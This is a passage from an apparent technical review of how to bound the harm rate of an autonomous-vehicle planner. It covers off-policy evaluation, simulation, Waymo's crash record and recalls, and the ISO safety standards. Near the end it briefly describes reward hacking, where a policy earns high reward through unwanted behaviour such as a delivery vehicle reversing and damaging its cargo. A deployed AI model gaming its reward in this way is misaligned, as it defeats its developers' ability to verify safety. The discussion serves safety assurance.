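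To infer the death rate from hard braking, however, the operator needs to know how many hard stops occur for each death, and meeting the limit would require at least 800,000. Nobody can estimate that ratio without data that include deaths, and a ratio taken from human drivers may not apply to a machine. In the fleet data below, human drivers have one crash with a serious injury or death for roughly every 18 injury crashes of any kind, while the driverless cars have one for every 61. The human ratio would have predicted about ten serious crashes for this fleet, but there were three. It overestimated serious crashes here, but it could underestimate them for a planner that brakes early in ordinary traffic and fails badly in some rare situation. The ratio is also likely to change if engineers penalize a minor event such as hard braking in the reward, because training would then reduce that event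 whether or not serious harm fell with it.

Extreme-value models try to estimate the ratio from the near misses themselves. An analyst records how close each encounter came to a collision, for example by time to collision, the seconds left before impact if nobody changes speed. The analyst then fits a curve to the closest encounters and extends it to the point of contact. A standard curve for the probability of going a further distance y beyond the threshold is

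(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape of the tail. Small errors in ξ have a huge effect. If contact lies ten times σ beyond the threshold, ξ = 0.1 gives a probability of about one in 1,000, ξ = 0 gives one in 22,000, and ξ = −0.1 makes a collision impossible. The method also assumes that collisions are simply near misses that went slightly further. A pedestrian whom the sensors never detected may produce no near misses at all.

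### Simulating rare events

In a simulator, the analyst can make dangerous situations much more frequent than on a real road, say by having more pedestrians step out, and then correct for this with importance weights. The same kind of weights make long off-policy estimates unreliable, but here the analyst can choose the sampling distribution to keep them manageable. This could greatly reduce the number of trips needed, since ordinary simulation would take some 4 billion trips to estimate a rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per trip to within about 10%.

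*TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that generates realistic traffic to estimate crash rates. In about 6,000 test runs over 936 hours, the planner of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, crashed 4.16 times per 1,000 miles, about 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. The planner received perfect information about nearby objects and traffic lights, so the figure excludes crashes caused by sensing errors. A rate this high is far easier to measure than one death in 10 million hours.

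A simulated harm rate is only as accurate as the simulator's model of how often dangerous situations arise and how other people react to them. Koopman and Wagner imagine a developer with 10 billion simulated miles, built on 100 million miles of recorded road data. An event that happens once per 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from those recordings. If there are 50 such hazards, about 18 will be missing, and one of those 18 will occur on average every 5 or 6 million miles of real driving. Running more simulations won't reveal the missing hazards unless someone adds them to the simulator.

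### Splitting a failure into independent causes

Another approach is to find separate failures that must coincide for someone to get hurt. Suppose the shuttle hits a pedestrian only if the planner makes a mistake and a separate emergency brake also fails. If each failure happens on one trip in 10,000 and the two are independent, both happen on one trip in 100 million. Showing that each failure is that rare takes about 30,000 trips without one, while showing directly that the combination is that rare would take 300 million.

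Independence is very hard to show, though. Suppose both failures occur only in fog, which affects 1% of trips, and each has an independent 1% chance of occurring on a foggy trip. Each still happens on one trip in 10,000 overall, so the separate tests look the same as before. But the two now coincide on one trip in a million, 100 times as often as if they were independent across all trips. To rule this out by testing, the operator would have to measure how often both failures occur together, which is the rare event it was trying to avoid measuring.

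### What a large fleet has shown

The robotaxi company Waymo publishes the crash record of its driverless cars, which had covered 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026. Waymo's intervals use an exact calculation for counts of rare events. Its published rates imply about 183 crashes with any injury, 80 with an airbag deployment and 3 with a serious injury or death, and the same calculation gives these intervals:

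| Crash outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | 95% interval | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 0.58 to 0.78 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 0.23 to 0.37 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.002 to 0.032 | 0.21 | −95% |

The Waymo crashes come from reports that companies must file with NHTSA, regardless of fault. The benchmark comes from police-reported crashes and estimated miles driven in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since crash rates vary a lot within a city. It also raises the benchmark for injury crashes to account for the 32% that people never report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%, so the conclusion does not depend on it. The comparison leaves out crashes in which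 nothing touched the Waymo vehicle, even if its driving may have contributed, because police data do not list such vehicles.

An independent study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), reached a similar result by another method. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, read the crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The ratio of the two rates was 0.32 (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40). For non-fatal injury crashes, the ratio was 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32). Part of that difference arises because 31 of the 64 cars were empty, so fewer people were at risk.

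Estimates for some of the smaller categories are still uncertain because they rest on few crashes. Teoh and colleagues found three crashes with cyclists, and their interval for the ratio of Waymo's rate to the human rate runs from 0.38 to 3.69, so Waymo's rate could be well below the human rate or more than three times as high. In Atlanta, Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance. Other companies publish little or no mileage, so nobody can calculate their rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) includes them by comparing the mix of crash types instead. Its results point the same way as the rate studies, but a company could have a reassuring mix of crashes and still crash too often.

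There are enough data to settle the comparison with average human drivers for injury crashes, airbag deployments and, across the whole fleet, serious injuries and deaths combined, but not for deaths alone. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles they studied, but only about one would be expected at the human rate. Waymo says that even its current mileage is too low for a statistical test of fatalities. At an assumed average of 20 miles per hour, 271.3 million miles is about 13.6 million hours, less than half of what the EU figure would require even if nobody had died.

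All of this evidence also came after the cars were on the road. Waymo was already carrying passengers without a driver when *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) reported just 74,000 driverless miles. Even with no crashes, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 41 crashes per million miles, ten times the human rate that Teoh and colleagues found. Waymo based its decision on hazard analysis, scenario tests, large-scale simulation, supervised driving and engineering judgement. Koopman and Wagner call the problem circular, because only deployment can resolve the uncertainty that makes deployment hard to justify. They would allow a launch on a reasonable expectation of safety, provided the developer investigates every incident and near miss and acts without waiting for fatal crashes to accumulate.

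## Which assumptions fail once the policy is deployed?

The assumptions behind pre-launch evidence have to remain true after launch, and deployment can break several of them. Some failures only loosen an off-policy bound, while others can make it too optimistic without any sign in the calculation.

### Actions missing from the log

HCOPE's estimate is correct on average only if the old planner has some chance of taking any action the new one might take in the same situation (π_b(a|s) > 0 wherever π_e(a|s) > 0). Researchers call this condition overlap. Many deployed planners violate it because they are deterministic, meaning they always choose the same action in the same situation.

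Suppose that both shuttle planners are deterministic and agree on 99% of decisions. A logged trip then has a weight of 1 if the new planner would have made the same 100 choices, and 0 otherwise. If the disagreements are independent, only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of the trips have a weight of 1. If the return is the fraction of trips without an injury, the estimate is at most 0.37, so the operator cannot guarantee an injury rate below 63%, even if no logged trip had an injury. The operator could guarantee at most one injury per million trips only if the planners disagreed on no more than one decision in 100 million, and there would be little reason to replace a planner with one that similar.

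When the new policy takes actions that the log does not cover, the bound is still valid but too loose to be useful. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) tightens it for single decisions by assuming that outcomes change gradually. If two situations are a distance d apart, their expected outcomes may differ by at most L × d, so outcomes in situations the log covers set bounds for nearby situations it does not. Suppose the old planner passes cyclists only with 1.5 metres of clearance and the new one would accept 1.0 metre. If passes at 1.5 metres never cause injuries, the injury probability at 1.0 metre is at most 0.5L. Keeping this bound below one in a million requires L to be below two in a million per metre. Engineers cannot confirm that figure from the log, and collision risk may rise sharply at some clearance instead of gradually.

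Khan and colleagues tested their intervals on a biological dataset converted into a decision problem. With L = 5 and 10,000 samples, the intervals contained the true value, give or take 0.01, in 98.4% of trials. With L = 5 and 1,000 samples, this fell to 70.6%, because the intervals include no margin for sampling error. With L = 2 and 10,000 samples, it was 9.5%. In most of the failures with L = 2, the covered data already contradicted the assumption, so the method could not produce an interval.

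Another option is to change the new policy so that it keeps the old action wherever the log cannot support a comparison with the new one. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (2026) does this for the choice of software tools. The log then identifies the difference in value between the modified policy and the old one, even though it may not identify either value. That could help an operator whose old planner already has an acceptable record. With a fully deterministic log, though, the rule would turn the new planner back into the old one. *DOLCE* (2025) also points out that changing the target policy is not the same as evaluating the original.

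*Kernel Metric Learning for In-Sample Off-Policy Evaluation of Deterministic RL Policies* (Lee, Guntara and colleagues, 2024) handles continuous actions, such as steering angles, by counting logged actions close to the new policy's choice as partial matches. This makes deterministic new policies easier to evaluate but adds some bias, and the log must still contain nearby actions. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) addresses the opposite case, where the old policy is deterministic, by using the randomness in people's clicks, which has no obvious counterpart in driving. The most dependable fix is to set up the old planner, before logging starts, to choose randomly among acceptably safe actions.

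### Unrecorded action probabilities

An analyst who uses human driving logs has to estimate π_b(a|s) with a model, because a human driver cannot record it at every decision as a randomising planner can.

Small errors compound over a trip. If the model underestimates each probability by 0.03%, a weight over 100 decisions is about 3% too high. A planner that injures someone on 3% of trips would appear almost harmless. Unlike the failure of overlap, this error makes the lower bound too high.

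Correct weights average 1, so the analyst can partly check the weights by averaging them. But over the shuttle's 200,000 trips, the average weight has a standard error of about 0.026, so a 3% error could easily go unnoticed. Overestimated and underestimated weights can also cancel in the average weight and still distort the average return.

A doubly robust estimate can still be accurate if its model of the returns is right, but an assessor then has to trust that model instead. The shuttle's own logs can easily be fixed by saving the probability of each choice when the planner makes it. There is no comparable fix for recordings of people, the usual source of a learned reward.

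### Causes the log leaves out

Even perfectly estimated probabilities can mislead if the driver knew something that the log doesn't record. Hidden information that influences both the action and the outcome is called a confounder. For sequential decisions, *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) requires the behaviour policy to choose each action using only the recorded history, plus randomness unrelated to what happens in the world.

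Suppose that drivers pass a parked van only when they can see that no child is standing behind it, and that the log records the van but not whether a child is there. Every logged pass is safe, so a new planner that always passes would look safe too, even though it would also pass when a child was there. The missing information can also distort a learned reward, which may penalize passing vans when drivers were only avoiding the child.

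Sensitivity analysis replaces the assumption of no hidden causes with a limit on their strength. One common version uses a number Λ, the largest factor by which hidden information could raise or lower the odds of an action. Suppose drivers passed the van in 20% of encounters (odds of 1 to 4) and one pass in 10,000 caused an injury. With no hidden causes, a planner that always passes would injure someone in one encounter in 10,000. At Λ = 2, the injuries might have happened where drivers were unusually reluctant to pass, at odds of 1 to 8. Each of those passes then represents nine encounters instead of five, and the worst-case injury rate rises to 1.8 per 10,000.

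If a trip had 100 decisions like this one, the factor of 1.8 could apply at each of them, and the bound would be useless. Even Λ = 1.01 would allow the injury rate to be 2.2 times the estimate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a bound for long tasks that is as tight as its assumptions allow, but the bound requires a hidden factor that does not persist from one decision to the next, which rules out fog and driver fatigue.

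The analyst also has to choose Λ, the assumed limit on how much a hidden factor can shift the odds of each action. One way is to remove a recorded factor such as rain, see how much the odds shift, and judge whether a hidden factor could plausibly shift them more. If the hidden factor is a child's presence and drivers never pass when a child is there, no finite Λ is large enough. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises against trusting an evaluation with a wide range of possible values until more data resolve the confounding.

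Confounding is much less of a problem when the old policy is a machine. If the operator logs everything the old planner used, no unrecorded information can have influenced its actions. The exception is when a safety driver or remote assistant stepped in, because they may have seen or known things that aren't in the log.

### New streets, seasons and sensors

The importance weights leave out the probabilities of starting situations and traffic behaviour, which is valid only if those probabilities are the same in the logged data and after deployment. A posterior bound requires the same condition because the policy's feature totals depend on those probabilities.

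Let u be the share of trips that fall outside the logged conditions. The overall harm rate is then

harm rate = (1 − u) × (rate in logged conditions) + u × (rate in other conditions)

If nothing is known about the other conditions, the harm rate in them could be as high as 1. If they make up 0.1% of trips (u = 0.1%), the upper bound on the overall harm rate cannot be below 0.1%, even if the shuttle is perfect everywhere else. That bound allows 1,000 injuries per million trips, while the limit is one per million.

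Plausibly, 0.1% of trips fall outside the logged conditions. Suppose the operator labels each of its 200,000 trips by its conditions, such as "heavy rain, school holiday, lane closed", and finds 200 labels that occur only once. By the Good-Turing rule, a standard estimate of how much a sample has missed, the chance of a new label on the next trip is about 200/200,000, or 0.1%. This estimate assumes that next year resembles last year. A change of sensors is worse, because if the planner receives images from a different camera, every trip is outside the logged conditions until someone shows that the change does not matter.

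The operator could lower the floor by testing in the unfamiliar conditions. To lower it from 0.1% to one in a million, the operator would have to show that harm occurs on fewer than one in 1,000 trips in those conditions, which takes about 3,000 trips without harm. If it waited for those trips to occur in normal service, it would need 3 million trips overall, as many as a direct test of the whole limit. Seeking out the conditions is much faster, but it works only for conditions someone has thought of.

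Distributionally robust evaluation allows for some change in the environment after deployment. Wang, Gao and Zha (2020), in *Reliable Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, consider every environment within a chosen distance of the logged one and calculate the policy's return in the worst of them. The distance depends on how much probability has to move and how far, so replacing dry roads with damp ones can count as a smaller change than replacing them with icy ones. They prove finite-sample guarantees that hold under such changes and do not require the logged time steps to be independent. The guarantees apply only to changes within the chosen distance and to a finite set of situations, all of which the old policy must visit. Last year's log is not enough to determine whether next winter's conditions will fall within that distance.

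Conformal methods have a similar limit. Foffano and colleagues use weights that correct for the change of policy, assuming that the environment responds as before. If conditions change too, coverage can fall below the promised level by as much as the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. With a distance of 0.05, a 95% range is guaranteed to be right only 90% of the time. Foffano and colleagues tested their method on a simulated inventory problem in which only the policy changed, so their results do not measure how well it works when conditions change, such as in a new season.

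The shuttle could also try to recognise unfamiliar conditions while driving and then stop or call for help. A detector that catches 99% of unfamiliar trips would cut the unprotected share from 0.1% to 0.001%, which is still ten trips per million. If it raised false alarms on 1% of ordinary trips, a year of 200,000 trips would include about 2,000 needless stops.

Detecting a hazard does not help if the policy then responds wrongly. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo car detected potentially impassable floodwater on a 40 mph road in April 2026, slowed down, and still drove in. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. Its interim remedy excluded times and places with a higher risk of flooding on high-speed roads, so the cars would be less likely to encounter the hazard. Narrowing the ODD like this is often the quickest way to reduce u, although passengers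 lose the service at those times and places.

### Traffic that does not react

The shuttle's log records how other road users responded to the old planner. HCOPE can use those responses properly because it reweights whole trips in which people reacted to what the shuttle did. When overlap fails, engineers often use log replay, which EU guidance accepts as a test method. The new planner drives in a simulator while the recorded traffic repeats its original movements. If the new planner brakes earlier than the old one did, the recorded car behind keeps going and hits it.

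*ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,636 scenarios in which a vehicle departs from its recorded path and the traffic around it has to respond. Replay produced a collision in 83% of them, but this is not a typical error rate because the scenarios were selected for requiring a response. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that replay inflates the overall collision rate but undercounts the collisions that the planner itself causes. Suppose a recorded driver stopped because the old shuttle pulled out. In replay, the driver still stops when a new shuttle hesitates, so replay misses a real conflict.

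Reactive simulators remove these errors but add their own. Some use simple rules for following and braking, while *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces the rules with learned agents that better resemble recorded driving. But a high realism score does not ensure that simulated traffic will react well to the tested vehicle. Zhang and colleagues explain that a popular realism benchmark lets the simulator control the tested vehicle as well as the traffic, so the simulator can coordinate them to avoid a crash. It cannot do that when the vehicle is driven by a planner that makes its own choices.

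The simulated images also affect test results. *RECAST* (2026) found that the same planner had different outcomes depending on how the simulator drew the other vehicles. In AETHER, one planner's object detector scored 0.380 on real images, 0.265 on simulated images from the recorded path and 0.242 on simulated images from three metres to the side. Those two simulated scores were the best among the seven methods compared. Li and colleagues therefore mark each simulated moment as trusted only while the vehicle stays close to the recorded path.

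Short tests can also miss problems that build up over a longer drive. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares scores for four-second planned paths with scores from simulated routes lasting several minutes, in which the planner's earlier driving affects the situations it faces later. The correlation was 0.90, high enough to help choose between planners. But a hesitation that barely lowers a four-second score can make a vehicle miss a green light, and such delays add up along the route.

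The shuttle operator's one good way to check its simulator is to simulate the old planner and compare the results with the log, for instance to see whether hard braking occurs on 2% of trips in both. Agreement would suggest that the simulator is accurate for common events under the old planner, but not for rare events or for driving that the old planner never attempted.

People may also change their behaviour over months as a fleet grows, and earlier logs cannot show this change. Suppose pedestrians step in front of the shuttle on 1% of trips and the shuttle fails to stop once in 10,000 of those cases, causing one injury per million trips. If pedestrians come to expect it to yield and start to step out on 5% of trips, the rate rises to five per million with no change to the software. Before expanding, the operator could run the full planned number of shuttles in one district and track how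 often people step out.

### A new policy with every update

A bound applies to one fixed policy, and each software update creates another. Evidence about the old version applies to the new version only to the extent that the two behave alike. If they would make different choices at any point in a share d of the old version's trips, the new version's harm rate can exceed the old one's by at most d. The operator can estimate d by running the new version in the background while the old one drives the shuttle. Even if the versions never differed in 200,000 trips, the rule of three would only limit d to 15 trips per million.

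Waymo's school-bus recall of December 2025 shows that one software update can introduce a fault, even in a fleet with far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes a fault in 3,067 vehicles, which stopped or slowed for school buses with flashing red lights and then drove on too early. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and it did not cause this problem until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. The software then wrongly identified some cars as blocking a stopped school bus and moved them.

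Waymo deployed that release widely in mid-September and replaced it between 5 and 17 November. Police issued 12 citations linked to the fault, and nobody was hit. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) gives the fleet's mileage as about two million miles a week, so the release covered very roughly 16 million miles. If no serious crash occurred in that distance, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.19 serious crashes per million miles, barely below the human benchmark of 0.21. Crash statistics therefore could not certify this release by themselves. They also could not reveal its fault, because passing a stopped school bus without hitting anyone does not count as a crash. Waymo found the cause by investigating a rise in these events. Tracking them separately for each release, with safety performance indicators, is therefore a better remedy than relying on the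 fleet's average.

When Waymo announced the recall, it cited its low rate of pedestrian injuries, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). That average was good even though its vehicles had illegally passed school buses. NHTSA's documents do not show whether a learned reward contributed, but a bound on average return would also miss this kind of specific failure.

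The update did not end the violations. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigator, describes an empty Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026 and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals. The human part of the safeguard failed when the assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it.

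In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's school-bus remedy was adequate, because most of the known incidents had happened after Waymo said the remedy was complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). Later in November, it recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over two other situations, closed freeway lanes and police hand signals (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

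Each fix needs its own evidence. To show with 95% confidence that an updated car wrongly passes fewer than one stopped school bus in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without a violation, and miles driven with no school bus in sight would not count.

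## What counts as evidence under ISO 26262 and the ISO standards that extend it?

Car manufacturers expect their suppliers to follow ISO 26262, so an assessor of the shuttle's new planner would probably start there. The standard sets numerical failure targets for hardware but not for software, and a trained policy is software. The ISO documents that extend it allow more use of statistics but contain little about learned rewards.

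### How ISO 26262 ranks hazards

ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when an electrical or electronic system malfunctions. Engineers list the possible malfunctions, consider each one in different driving situations, and give every combination three ratings. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, set out the scales:

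- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries that people may not survive).
- Exposure, the probability of being in the situation, runs from E1 (very low) to E4 (high).
- Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

The ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. Hazards below A get the label QM, for "quality management", which means ordinary quality control is enough. The standard presents the levels as a lookup table, but if no rating is zero, the sum of the three digits gives the same result: 10 is D, 9 is C, 8 is B, 7 is A, and anything lower is QM.

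Suppose a fault stops the shuttle's planner from yielding to pedestrians. The injuries could be fatal (S3), people cross the route on most trips (E4), and nobody is at the wheel to brake (C3), so the hazard is ASIL D. In a car with an attentive driver who could easily brake in time (C1), the same fault would be ASIL B.

Engineers then write a safety goal, such as "the shuttle must yield to pedestrians on crossings", for each hazard that has an ASIL. They break each goal down into requirements for the whole system, then for its hardware and software, and finally for individual software units. Testing runs in the opposite direction, from individual units up to the complete vehicle. Engineers draw this process as a V, in which every test on the right checks a specification on the left. A higher ASIL calls for more rigorous methods at each step.

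### Why software has no failure rate

ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for random hardware faults, such as a chip wearing out or a stray particle flipping a bit, because engineers can estimate how often they occur. At ASIL D, these faults should violate a safety goal less than once per 100 million hours.

Software doesn't wear out, and a coding error gives the same wrong result whenever the same inputs and internal state recur, so ISO 26262 classes software faults as systematic. Developers have to prevent or find them through clear requirements, design reviews, automated code analysis and testing. The standard sets no failure probability for software at any ASIL.

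This is a convention, and other engineers have treated software differently. Littlewood and Strigini calculated failure rates for aircraft software, which makes sense because the inputs that trigger a fault arrive unpredictably. But the software part of ISO 26262 sets no target failure rate for an assessor to compare with theirs. Even if the operator proved that its planner injures fewer than one person per million trips, the assessor would still ask for the requirements, the design and the test reports.

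*Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (Radlak, Szczepankiewicz et al., 2019) states that a developer must either supply every document the standard requires or argue convincingly that a particular one is unnecessary. A performance bound could support such an argument. But a bound on average performance would be a poor substitute for a code review or a unit test, because it doesn't locate specific faults as they do.

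Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) propose a clearer role for confidence bounds in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*. ISO 26262 defines controllability by the driver's timely reactions, which makes little sense when there is no driver. They suggest measuring how reliably the vehicle can hand over to a backup system and reach a safe stop in time. They would grade this ability by a lower confidence bound on the success rate, and would reject any grade reported without the sample size, the definition of failure and the test conditions.

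The shuttle's operator could produce this evidence. If it triggered 3,000 faults on a test track and the shuttle stopped safely every time, the rule of three would put the success rate above 99.9% with 95% confidence. The result would hold only for the tested faults and conditions. Shinde and colleagues warn that a backup can perform worse in service than designed, for instance when something blocks the shoulder where the vehicle should stop. The bound would also cover only the backup system, not the trained planner's ordinary driving.

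### Behaviour that nobody specified

The V-shaped process depends on engineers specifying what the software should do before they build it, but machine learning is most useful for tasks they can't fully specify. For example, nobody has written a complete definition of what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, so developers supply thousands of examples instead.

Radlak and colleagues review several attempts to apply ISO 26262 to machine learning. Salay and colleagues found that about 70% of the standard's techniques for individual software units could be used directly or adapted. That figure does not measure how well the techniques catch the new kinds of fault that learning introduces. Kuwajima and colleagues judged that missing requirements and a lack of robustness did the most damage to the quality of learned models, and that the difficulty of interpreting a model mattered less.

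Radlak and colleagues propose fitting the extra work, such as requirements for datasets, into the documents that ISO 26262 already calls for. They limit the proposal to supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labelled with the correct answer, and exclude networks that steer directly from raw sensor data.

A policy trained on a learned reward is harder to fit into these standards. The reward serves as a specification, since it determines which driving counts as good, but it is itself produced by training. A test that compares the policy with the reward can pass even if both are wrong about passing school buses. The operator would need separate written requirements, such as "never pass a school bus with flashing red lights", and tests for each.

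### SOTIF: harm without a malfunction

If the shuttle injures someone because its planner never learned to expect children near parked vans, nothing has malfunctioned. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers such cases. It defines the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from an inadequate specification of what the vehicle should do, or from a system that performs too poorly to carry it out. A learned reward that ignores red lights could reasonably count as an inadequate specification, but the standard offers no test for this problem.

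ISO 21448 (SOTIF) also covers hazards that rank as minor under ISO 26262. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The car may mistake a smaller road for a nearby motorway and offer the feature there. They rate this hazard S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability, and the total of 6 makes it QM. Under ISO 21448, however, engineers must assess the remaining risk whenever severity and controllability are both above zero.

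Developers compare that risk with an acceptance criterion. ISO 21448 lets them set the number themselves if they justify it from established principles. One principle, positive risk balance, requires the system to do less harm overall than human drivers. Another requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable". A statistical bound could help show a positive risk balance, but it could not show that reducing the risk further was impracticable.

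Developers next turn the criterion into validation targets, which are measurable results that the system must achieve in simulation, on a track or on the road. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, each class of scenarios gets its own target, and the tests must provide statistical confidence that the system meets it. Among the ISO standards, SOTIF is therefore where a performance bound is most likely to count as evidence.

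The arithmetic behind the targets is

injuries per trip = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + … + r

where f is how often a class of scenarios occurs per trip, p is the probability of an injury each time, and r covers everything outside the listed classes. Suppose the shuttle's operator allots half of its limit of one injury per million trips to pedestrians who step out, and that this happens on 1% of trips. The target is then 0.0000005 / 0.01, or one injury per 20,000 encounters. By the rule of three, meeting it takes 60,000 encounters without an injury. Ordinary service would need 6 million trips to produce that many, but the operator can stage or simulate encounters much faster.

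Short scenarios also suit off-policy evaluation. If an encounter involves three decisions instead of the 100 in a whole trip, the average squared weight is 1.05³, or about 1.16, instead of 131. The log's roughly 2,000 encounters would then have an effective sample size of about 1,700. If none of them injured anyone, the rule of three would suggest an injury rate below about one in 580 encounters, a bound roughly 35 times the target. For whole trips, the same rough calculation gives a bound 2,000 times the limit. The guaranteed bound from the empirical Bernstein inequality would be much weaker, at about 4% per encounter.

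This calculation reweights only the decisions within the encounter, so it assumes that the new planner would arrive in the same situations as the old one. If the new planner approaches crossings faster, the old planner's encounters no longer represent the ones it would face.

The last term, r, is the hardest to bound because it includes hazardous scenarios that nobody has thought of. Under ISO 21448, developers should search for these scenarios and make them as rare as possible.

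### ISO's guidance on AI and automated driving

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (December 2024), adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can publish sooner than a full standard. Its introduction explains that uses of AI vary too widely and change too fast for detailed requirements, so the document focuses on principles for building a safety argument specific to each project. It discusses how to combine numerical targets with qualitative arguments, so a statistical performance bound would be admissible as evidence, but it sets no general threshold for the bound to meet.

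In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, Hawkins (2025) works through the example of a network that detects stop signs. Safety engineers start from the number of signs the vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles and derive the requirement that the network detect the sign in 95% of video frames within 80 metres. Further requirements limit false detections and errors in the sign's position. The training data must be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. People outside the development team build the dataset for the final check, adding difficult cases such as half-hidden signs in fog.

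Hawkins then combines the three requirements into one score, mean average precision, with a minimum of 0.90. The developer has to justify the claim that a network scoring 0.90 meets all three. An operator relying on expected return would likewise have to justify the conversion h from a score to a rate of harm. The stop-sign developer has an easier task because every image has a correct answer to check the score against, while most of the shuttle's decisions have none.

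PAS 8800 also doesn't cover how to break the vehicle's overall risk limit down into targets for the AI component. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that PAS 8800 assumes this has already been done, and argues that the assumption fails for systems that drive themselves but can ask a person to take over.

PAS 8800 has a section on deriving safety requirements for supervised learning but none on reinforcement learning. Abbaspour and colleagues describe its data provisions as covering supervised, semi-supervised and unsupervised learning. The final draft, dated August 2024, includes a short annex section titled "Alignment of intention". *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), a study of language models in vehicles, reports that PAS 8800 gives value alignment only a few short sections and lists reward modelling among the methods for achieving it. An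 assessor would still need evidence that the learned reward itself is right.

ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification from 2025, covers the design and testing of complete automated driving systems. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) lists its main elements as risk criteria, validation metrics, several layers of testing and monitoring after launch, all supporting a safety case for a particular feature and environment. A bound on injuries could serve as a validation result. One annex applies PAS 8800 to AI components in automated driving, so ISO/TS 5083 probably adds little on learned rewards beyond PAS 8800.

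### AMLAS and reinforcement learning

These documents require an argument but don't dictate its structure. Researchers at the University of York offer a structure in AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) first published as guidance. Its six stages are defining the component's role in the system, setting its safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it, and deploying it. Each stage has a template that developers fill in with claims and evidence, and the completed templates together form a safety case for the component. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) say AMLAS focuses mainly on supervised learning from data collected in advance.

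*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL. Plans for training, testing and verification replace the fixed datasets, and developers must record the reward function in a log. Imrie and colleagues advise treating the reward as little more than a sign of training progress. They recommend that the verification team use measures tied to actual hazards and look for reward hacking, where a policy earns a high reward through unwanted behaviour. For example, a delivery vehicle might learn to drive everywhere in reverse and damage its cargo.

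Imrie and colleagues' demonstration uses a simulated vehicle that must reach a goal with a probability of at least 60%, collide on no more than 10% of missions and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. In 500 random verification trials, it reached the goal 60.8% of the time, collided in 5.4% of trials and averaged 15.5 steps in unsafe zones. They accept these results as meeting the requirements. In 250 harder trials that started near the obstacle, success fell to 57.6% and the average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.5 steps, so they advise returning to an earlier stage.

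A confidence bound would have raised doubts sooner. With 500 trials, the 95% lower bound on the success rate is about 57%, below the required 60%. If the true rate were 60.8%, showing that the vehicle meets the requirement would take about 10,000 trials. The collision result is more secure, with an upper bound of about 7%. The average time in unsafe zones doesn't show whether individual missions exceeded 20 steps. Confidence bounds could easily be added to AMLAS-RL's verification stage, where the operator can run the new policy directly and needs no importance weights.

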